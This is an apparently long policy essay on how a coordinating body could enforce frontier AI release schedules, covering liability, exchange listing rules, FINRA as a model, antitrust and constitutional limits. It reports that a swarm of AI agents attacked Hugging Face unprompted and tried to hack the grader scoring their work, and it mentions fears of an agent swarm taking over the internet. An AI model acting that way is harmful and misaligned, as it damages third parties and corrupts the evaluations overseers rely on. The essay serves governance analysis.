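A lawsuit can be expensive for a developer, but it usually comes after the harm and takes years. One early case concerns an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. According to Duball, the plaintiffs in a class action in San Francisco accuse OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy is not a sufficient defence.

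Someone harmed by an early release would have a harder case. If criminals used Birch's model to attack a hospital, the hospital might have to show that the criminals could not have done it with another model. A published schedule could help the hospital, because Birch would have ignored a precaution that its own industry considered reasonable.

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed safety regulations. He adds that liability alone is not enough, and Mowshowitz agrees. OpenAI also supports liability for severe harm in its June blueprint. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI states this only as a principle, and that whether developers take their other duties seriously will depend on a workable legal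 standard. Until courts or legislators provide one, a developer can only guess at p and F. Duball notes that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

Insurers could act sooner, because they set their prices before anything goes wrong. An insurer might charge more, or refuse coverage, if a developer didn't follow the body's schedule. In the nineteenth century, American insurers inspected the steam boilers they covered. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to estimate the risk, but nobody has comparable data on frontier models.

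Stock exchanges can set conditions for the companies they list. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange, proposed AI safety standards on 1 December. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) explains that companies would need an annual independent examination of their AI risk policies and safeguards, and would have to report on them publicly. The SEC has to consider the proposal first, but that process can start quickly. In 2019, the SEC published its *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change to Adopt Rule 14.425* (2019) 13 days after the exchange filed the rule, which required its listed companies to publish long-term policies.

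The weakness of the proposal is that it would apply only to companies that choose this exchange. According to the Long-Term Stock Exchange's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company can list there and on another exchange at the same time, and investors can trade its shares on either. A developer that disliked the safety standards could list only elsewhere. A similar rule at the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq would be much harder to avoid, especially for developers that want to sell shares to the public.

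The SEC could write its own rule covering every listed company, but this might take a long time. *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?*, in the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, recounts how the SEC issued non-binding guidance on disclosing cyber risks in 2011 and 2018, and made a binding rule only in 2023. An annual examination would also do little to prevent a developer from launching in week six of a ten-week schedule, although investors might learn about the early launch from it afterwards.

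### How developers have kept their promises

If none of these penalties is available, a body has to rely on developers' promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about eight earlier promises, the first of which dated from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, for which 11 scored zero.

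These scores may be too harsh, since a company can protect its weights without telling anybody how. But they show that outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept its promise. A promise about a launch date should be easier to check, because everyone can see when a product goes on sale.

Even then, a developer can argue about what counts as a release. Google had promised to publish safety information about its significant new models. In March 2025, it made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available to the public without a model card reporting its safety tests. Google told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". A short model card followed about three weeks later, and in August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its promise. A release schedule would therefore have to specify whether it covers previews and experimental versions,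 or developers could use those labels to launch early.

A developer can also stop cooperating if it never promised to continue. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested several of Anthropic's models, but White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Anthropic decided not to submit Mythos 5.1 in September. The institute had paused its riskiest hacking tests by then, so Anthropic's decision may have prevented less testing than it normally would have.

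California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer wrote the body's schedule into its framework, the state could enforce that schedule. However, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about 0.3% of what Birch would gain by launching early. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance in other states and countries.

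### The September calls to slow down

In September 2026, the heads of the leading developers said publicly that they wanted to go more slowly. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI was increasingly helping to build better AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what misbehaving agents could do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. An extra year or two before models reached critical abilities would give researchers time to make them safer.

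The plan has three steps. First, each developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so they can check whether it is following its safety practices and report incidents. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second needs government support, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

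White reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the call, and that Altman promised OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent evaluators but wanted to spread AI's benefits faster. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry accused the American companies of "fearmongering" and said China had no plans to slow down.

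Developers in an assurance game would respond like this, because each would wait if it were sure the others would too. But so would developers who had no intention of waiting, since praising an essay doesn't commit them to anything. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares. A leader has more to gain than its rivals from an agreement that keeps everyone in their current position. This is a good reason for somebody other than Amodei to set the pace, even if he is right about the danger.

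Two weeks later, the same companies signed the White House's Joint Commitment, which did not require them to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Chinese newspaper 新京报 reported in *加强对前沿人工智能模型的安全管控 美国多家科技企业签署协议* (2026) that the companies did agree to meet regularly to work out common standards. The agreement might therefore still help them coordinate.

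The commitment now has deadlines. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the White House expects each company to have an internal safety team and an outside evaluator by 31 December, and internal controls and a review committee by 31 January 2027. Nobody has said what will happen to a company that misses them. In early December, several developers also signed the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III and promise human control over AI. It is unclear whether the principles are binding.

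By November, outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic, and Amodei was asking for legislation that would include limits on the speed of AI progress. Anthropic also released its next model, version 5.2, that month. The release did not break Anthropic's promise, because Amodei had said that pacing does not mean stopping training or technical progress. But such a promise is hard to check, since outsiders can't know when Anthropic would otherwise have released the model. A coordinating body could much more easily check a schedule with a date and a named group of users.

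### Open weights

If a developer launches a hosted model too early, a large daily fine or a court order might get it to withdraw the model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a penalty can only discourage the next developer, so the body has to act before publication. That may be possible if the developer announces its plans. Moonshot announced its deadline for publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days in advance, but nobody outside China had the power to make it wait.

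A developer that gives its model away may also have different reasons for launching early, such as wanting users, recruits, or customers for its hosting service more than immediate sales. Banning paid access would cost it little, and people could still download the weights. Governments could order American websites to remove the files, but attackers could still get them from a single copy on a foreign site.

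### Foreign developers and other non-members

A foreign developer can ignore a fine from an American body, and expulsion is no threat if it never joined. The Center for American Progress counts the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot among the world's frontier developers, although it thinks the leading American ones are clearly ahead.

Most developers need advanced chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that governments let companies accumulate large numbers of these chips only if they accept oversight. Countries without a certified system of regulation could not import the chips. Belfield considers this practical because only one to three companies worldwide carry out some steps in making AI chips, whereas each of the controlled goods used in nuclear technology has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

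Belfield acknowledges that the idea depends on frontier models still needing huge amounts of computing, and that building such institutions could take years or decades. The early evidence is discouraging, because Moonshot matched Anthropic's June model by October despite existing US restrictions on chip exports to China. The restrictions may have delayed Moonshot, but they gave nobody a say in when it released its model.

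The Chinese government could stop Moonshot much faster. It already controls when Chinese researchers may publish software flaws, and it has its own reasons for concern. According to White, the head of China's Ministry of State Security described AI in September as a potential threat to the Communist Party, partly because of cyberattacks. Amodei mentions that the American and Chinese governments have taken steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could give each side some warning of what the other is about to face, but it can't delay a release.

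Non-members also make it harder for members to trust the schedule. Suppose Birch has four rivals, each 95% likely to wait. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four wait is 0.95^4, or 81%. That is below the 94% Birch needed with the smaller fine, so Birch launches even though all four would probably have waited. With the larger fine, Birch needs only 50%, so it keeps to the schedule. A body that can't recruit every developer therefore needs stricter penalties for its members, which may make developers less willing to join.

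### Use inside the company

A release schedule normally sets when outsiders may use a model. The developer's own staff can use it from the start, to write software or to help build the next model. This makes waiting easier for the developer to accept, but during a long delay the developer could pull further ahead of rivals that have no similar model.

Internal use can also harm outsiders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hack the "grader" scoring their work, according to Amodei. Developers use graders to train and test models, so a rule about public release would probably not have prevented the attack.

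A rule about internal use would be much harder to enforce than a launch date. Suppose Birch could gain $300 million by secretly using a restricted model, with a 10% chance of getting caught. It would keep its membership unless somebody found out, so the condition becomes:

G < p × (F + V)

With V still at $150 million, the fine would have to exceed $2.85 billion. If evaluators inside the company raised the chance of detection to 80%, a fine of $225 million would be enough. The *Safety and Security Framework* notes that the Pentagon already stations staff in weapons factories to watch work as it happens, and proposes independent examiners inside AI companies. SB 53 takes a smaller step by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

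Evaluators would also need to know what to forbid. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) thinks it more practical to require tests before a developer uses a model to build its successor than to ban AI from improving itself. But Lorica asks who would set the criteria, and whether a ban would cover an ordinary coding agent that improves part of the training process. Covering such agents would force developers to stop work they now do every day, but exempting them would let a developer divide a forbidden project into small improvements that each looked harmless to the evaluators.

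## Who should run and pay for such a body, and would it be lawful?

Most American plans for a coordinating body borrow from FINRA, the private organisation that regulates securities brokers. Brokers pay for FINRA and help to run it, but it can still fine them or put them out of business. It has this power because federal law makes brokers join and a federal agency, the SEC, supervises it. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would start without a law requiring companies to join or a federal agency supervising it.

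### How FINRA works

*FINRA's Sky Isn't Falling (Just Yet)*, an article by the law firm Carlton Fields, describes FINRA as a private Delaware corporation. FINRA writes rules of conduct for brokerage firms, monitors their compliance, runs the exams brokers must pass, and refers suspected fraud and insider trading to the SEC. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and its most important decisions.

Self-regulation in the securities industry has had a legal basis since the 1930s, but Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organisation until 1983, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*. A broker that FINRA expels today can rarely stay in the securities business, so it stands to lose the whole company, while expulsion would have cost Birch $150 million in the earlier example.

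FINRA's board has 22 to 25 members, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). One is the chief executive, ten come from the industry and the rest represent the public, so public governors always outnumber industry ones. But FINRA says the board itself appoints the public governors, from candidates proposed by its nominating committee.

FINRA's public majority may not last. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026) traces it to a scandal at FINRA's predecessor, which regulated brokers and ran the Nasdaq stock market. In 1996, the SEC found that the predecessor had policed Nasdaq badly and that Nasdaq dealers had too much influence over it. The SEC ordered it to give independent members a larger role. On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats. The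 smallest board allowed would have seven industry governors, five public ones and the chief executive.

FINRA argues that the old conflict of interest ended when its predecessor sold Nasdaq in 2006, that its board needs more industry expertise, and that professional staff make the enforcement decisions. These arguments may be sound for brokers, but they would not help an AI body much, because if Alder and Birch had seats on its board, they would be voting on each other's launch dates.

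### FINRA's record

FINRA can label a high-risk firm "restricted" to warn off investors. Kahn describes a study by SLCG Economic Consulting, which found that FINRA labeled no firms in the first year after it gained this power. SLCG looked at public records of customer complaints, regulatory problems and links to expelled firms, and found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises lawyers in securities disputes, so it has some interest in finding fault. Its criteria may also have been stricter than FINRA's, but FINRA still missed a high-risk firm if even one of the 13 deserved the label.

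Brad Bennett, who used to run enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to obey the rules. Birch made the same calculation when it faced a $100 million fine. Whistleblowers have also accused FINRA of doing little about problem brokers at major firms. In *FINRA Governance Review*, published by an association of lawyers who represent investors, Stoltmann and Edwards argue that the industry has substantial control over FINRA despite the public governors.

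Defenders of the model mostly answer that the alternatives are worse. David Sacks, who usually opposes regulation of technology, thought a body like FINRA would be better than direct government control of frontier AI. In an essay for the Cato Institute, Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, credits FINRA with keeping up with its industry and using the industry's expertise while the government retains oversight. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the best model but thinks it may be the closest thing available under the current administration. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, accepts self-regulation only as one part of a system of AI regulation.

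The critics haven't shown that a government agency would have caught the 13 firms, and the defenders haven't shown otherwise.

An AI body would probably be easier for its members to control than FINRA is. FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, and if they all paid equal fees, each would provide about 0.03% of its budget. In an AI body with six members, each would provide about 17%. Losing an average member's fees would barely affect FINRA, but it might force the AI body to lay off staff.

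### When developers pay their assessors

Credit-rating agencies are the standard cautionary example for this kind of funding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate the bonds the banks were selling. A bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could go to another, and the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage bonds that later failed. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, call this the closest parallel to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

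Suppose each auditor has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and Alder can ask three auditors and submit only the most favourable report. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%. The unilateralist's curse therefore applies to auditors as well as developers. A body can avoid this problem by assigning the auditor or by requiring Alder to submit every report.

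In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), Google proposes letting developers hire their own auditors, at least at first. A developer could respond to the auditor's findings and plan corrections before the auditor finished the report, which would then go confidentially to the regulatory organisation. Confidentiality is reasonable because criminals could use a public report to find weak safeguards, but it would also prevent outsiders from telling a strict audit from a lenient one. In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026) wants public summaries of the findings, with narrow exceptions for security risks and trade secrets, and a board on which most members represent the public interest.

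Google, like Demis Hassabis, thinks the body would need industry money to hire good researchers. In an interview on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026), Google's Kent Walker says that an industry-funded body could pay computer scientists market salaries and change its standards every few months, which legislators cannot do.

Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government body can attract talented staff. It carried out some of the most useful outside tests of Mythos Preview. The American equivalent, CAISI, has had a harder time. Kahn reports that its director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. A private body would be better protected from that kind of interference. But the rejection of that candidate also shows how hard it is to find an expert with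 no ties to a developer.

Even if developers have to provide most of the money, they don't have to control it. Gondwe suggests that the law should require the payments and that somebody independent should administer them. Alder would then owe its share whether or not it liked its last assessment. Gondwe also wants limits on how freely officials can move between the regulator and the companies. These would make assessors less likely to go easy on a future employer, but would also make the jobs harder to fill.

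### Splitting the body into three

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, would separate three jobs. The first is writing the standards that define "safe" and "tested", which AI companies should not fund. The second is building shared testing tools, which the companies could fund through an engineering group such as MLCommons. The third is carrying out the evaluations, which public-interest organisations would do. Nguyen and colleagues suggest combining the defence expertise of the research organisation RAND with the civil-rights expertise of the Center for Democracy & Technology. Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, so both know the government side well.

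This partly answers Hassabis. The computing is expensive, and industry would pay for much of it under this plan. Writing standards mostly requires people, so it costs far less, and a foundation or government could plausibly afford it. Nguyen and colleagues don't name anyone who would pay for it.

They would also tie funding to access. A developer would sign a multi-year agreement covering both its payments and access to its models, including those it uses only internally. Developers now grant access one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements, so a company that disliked one assessment could refuse the next. Under the combined agreement, it could not quietly withdraw money or access. The evaluators would still depend partly on industry money, but they would know several years ahead how much they would receive.

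The planned Standards Authority would presumably use its founders' money to pay for writing the standards, an arrangement Nguyen and colleagues want to prevent. The authority could improve on this by handing the standards to a separate board with its own funding, but nobody has announced such a plan.

### Secrets

A body that saw every leading developer's models before release would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. It could reduce the risk by testing the models on the developers' servers, so that it never held any weights. But anyone who broke into its systems could still learn which models were most dangerous and which safeguards had failed. The developers could also watch the tests run on their servers and train their next models to pass them.

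Too much secrecy would make the body less useful. If intelligence agencies classified all of its findings, a hospital could not learn what to prepare for. Nguyen and colleagues want the body to set three levels of disclosure before it makes its first sensitive discovery: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. A small group of intelligence officials would tell the testers about current threats but would not write the tests. A body that ran staged releases would need another level for the early-access group, whose members have to know more than the public but mostly lack security clearances.

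### Small developers

Small companies have reason to worry about a body that their largest competitors set up. According to Just Security, the Frontier Model Forum has no start-ups or smaller companies as members. If the new body works the same way, a small developer will have no say in the standards and no certificate to show its customers. But joining could be a burden too, because an audit takes a much larger share of a 50-person company's time than of Google's.

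It matters a lot who sets the threshold for a frontier model. Google proposes to start with models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train and then switch to a test of dangerous capabilities. If the largest developers controlled that test, they could set it low enough to burden start-ups, or high enough to exempt their own cheaper models. The *Washington Examiner* article argues that members should not control it at all. FINRA reserves three of its ten industry seats for small firms, according to its election notice, which gives them representation but not enough votes to block anything.

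Frazier raised with Walker the risk that rules written by people from today's leading companies would suit the way those companies build models and discourage other approaches. Walker replied that the body should regulate what models do, not how developers make them. That would help, but large companies could still survive long delays more easily than smaller ones.

### Would allies accept it?

Google hopes that other countries will sign reciprocity agreements, under which a model that passed the American review would automatically pass theirs. Kahn compares this to drug regulation, where many regulators rely heavily on decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration. Access to the American market would encourage foreign developers to meet the same standard.

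Nguyen and colleagues expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to resist an industry-funded American body that sets international standards. They propose reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups from the start. Gondwe worries more about countries in Africa, Latin America and Asia, which might have to accept a standard that ignores their problems, such as models that fail in local languages.

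A private body might still be more acceptable abroad than a US agency. Frazier argues this in the abstract of *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). The events of June partly support him, because the US government cut foreigners off from Mythos 5 and then restored access to American organisations first. But a private body under federal supervision might have to carry out the same order. Allies would probably want a guaranteed place in the early-access group as well as a seat on the board.

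### Why an agreement to wait could break the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves. For most others, they weigh the harms to competition against the benefits. A release schedule is legally risky because it restricts when competitors can sell their products, and users may have to pay for older models in the meantime.

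Safety may not be enough of a defence. In 1978, a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against the society, holding that it could not justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself was unsafe. Alder and Birch would have a better case if they could show that their schedule led to better products or kept the market working, for example by preventing attacks that would drive customers away from AI.

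A detailed agreement also carries more legal risk than a vague one. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, discusses Anthropic's view that a credible pause needs to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. These terms make a pause more likely to work, but they also make it look more like an agreement among competitors about when to sell. Using a neutral body may not solve the problem, because a court could decide that the developers are making promises to one another through it.

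Nobody knows how a court would rule, and this uncertainty discourages cooperation. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already public. A March article in Lawfare suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators. The International Center for Law & Economics points out that most of the harm from such uncertainty is invisible, because it consists of joint projects that companies never start. ProMarket argues that even an alliance of large technology companies formed to share security information could violate Section 1.

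The current administration seems unlikely to bring such a case. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, who called it "a blessing" that at least five frontier developers keep overtaking each other. But a release schedule would slow the competition he was praising. A later administration or a state government could also take a different view, and so could a customer, who can sue for three times the damage.

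### Guidance, letters and exemptions

Before signing an agreement, developers could describe it to the Justice Department under its business review procedure. The department would reply with a letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge the agreement. A favourable letter would be useful evidence of good faith, but the department can change its mind, and the letter doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs. It also covers only the agreement the companies described, so they might need another letter if they admitted a new member or doubled the length of the schedule.

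General guidance would help more companies but give each one less certainty. The Mercatus Center notes that in February the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on new guidance for collaborations between competitors. That guidance could include an example of a lawful release schedule, but courts would not have to follow the guidance.

Congress could give much stronger protection, and a bill from July is close to what a coordinating body needs. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) would exempt agreements to reduce certain AI security risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting the release" of AI. It would also exempt limits on training and testing, and good-faith exchanges of security information.

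The bill protects an agreement only if reducing these risks is its "exclusive purpose". Alder earns more when Birch waits, so a challenger could argue that profit was also a purpose of their schedule. Independent reasons for each delay, with a published end date, would make that argument harder. An American exemption would also not protect the companies from competition law in the European Union or anywhere else they sell their models.

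Federal supervision can itself provide some protection from antitrust law. In 1975, the Supreme Court held that the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions were immune from antitrust law because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. A law that let a federal agency approve or reject release schedules might protect developers similarly, but it would also raise the question of how much power Congress can give a private body.

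### How much power can a private body have?

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress generally can't give a private organisation power over other people unless the organisation remains subordinate to public officials who make the final decision. The Harvard Law Review's *Alpine Securities Corp. v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024) says the doctrine seemed "dead to both academia and the courts" until a small brokerage, Alpine, used it to challenge FINRA.

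FINRA had tried to expel Alpine through a fast-track procedure. In November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues* (2025). The ruling was preliminary and left most of FINRA's powers in place. The dissenting judge would have stopped the whole procedure. The law firm Quinn Emanuel points out that the majority twice noted that FINRA was not enforcing a federal law or regulation against Alpine. A body that enforced safety rules written by Congress might therefore face a stronger challenge.

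The ruling would matter most to an AI body in an urgent case. Suppose federal law requires Birch to have the body's permission to launch, the body refuses in week six of a ten-week schedule, and the federal agency needs two months to review the refusal. If Birch must wait for the review, the schedule will be over before any public official decides. But if Birch can launch during the review, the eighty organisations lose the weeks they were supposed to get. Congress could solve this by giving the agency a deadline of a few days, or by letting the agency itself issue a short temporary order while it considers the case.

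Frazier recommends fixed deadlines of this kind, rules on whether a developer can release a model with interim safeguards during an appeal, and a designated federal court. But he doubts that Congress can simply copy FINRA. In the 1930s, the SEC's chairman said that stock exchanges should lead and the government should keep a shotgun "behind the door". In 1975, after self-regulation had missed too many problems, Congress gave the SEC much more control. Frazier expects the same to happen to an AI body. The body may be unconstitutional unless the government supervises it closely, but close supervision may make it as slow as the agency it was supposed to replace.

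He proposes dividing the work by how much force it involves. Private organisations could do research, write standards and test models. A federal agency would have to make any decision to compel disclosure, impose a penalty or block a release, or at least review it promptly before it took effect. For example, a private body could recommend that Birch wait until week ten, but only the government could require it. Amodei's proposed federal agency would avoid the problem of private power because public officials would run the tests and make the decision.

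Frazier would also replace a single FINRA for AI with several smaller bodies. One for hacking risks would answer to CISA, the cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set common thresholds and minimum standards. Specialist bodies would probably understand the risks in their field better, but somebody would have to combine their decisions into one release date for a model that posed both kinds of risk. Frazier hopes that competing evaluators will improve one another's methods. But credit-rating agencies competed for business from the issuers they rated, which gave them a reason to be lenient, so developers should not be able to choose their evaluator.

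A compulsory schedule might also conflict with the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025) argue that a government restriction on publishing open models, or on offering access to hosted ones, would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. Courts rarely allow these. They think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights themselves, so the government might still win some cases, but they conclude that its authority would have to come from Congress. Developers who voluntarily agreed to wait would not have this problem, because the First Amendment restricts the government, but they would need the antitrust exemption.
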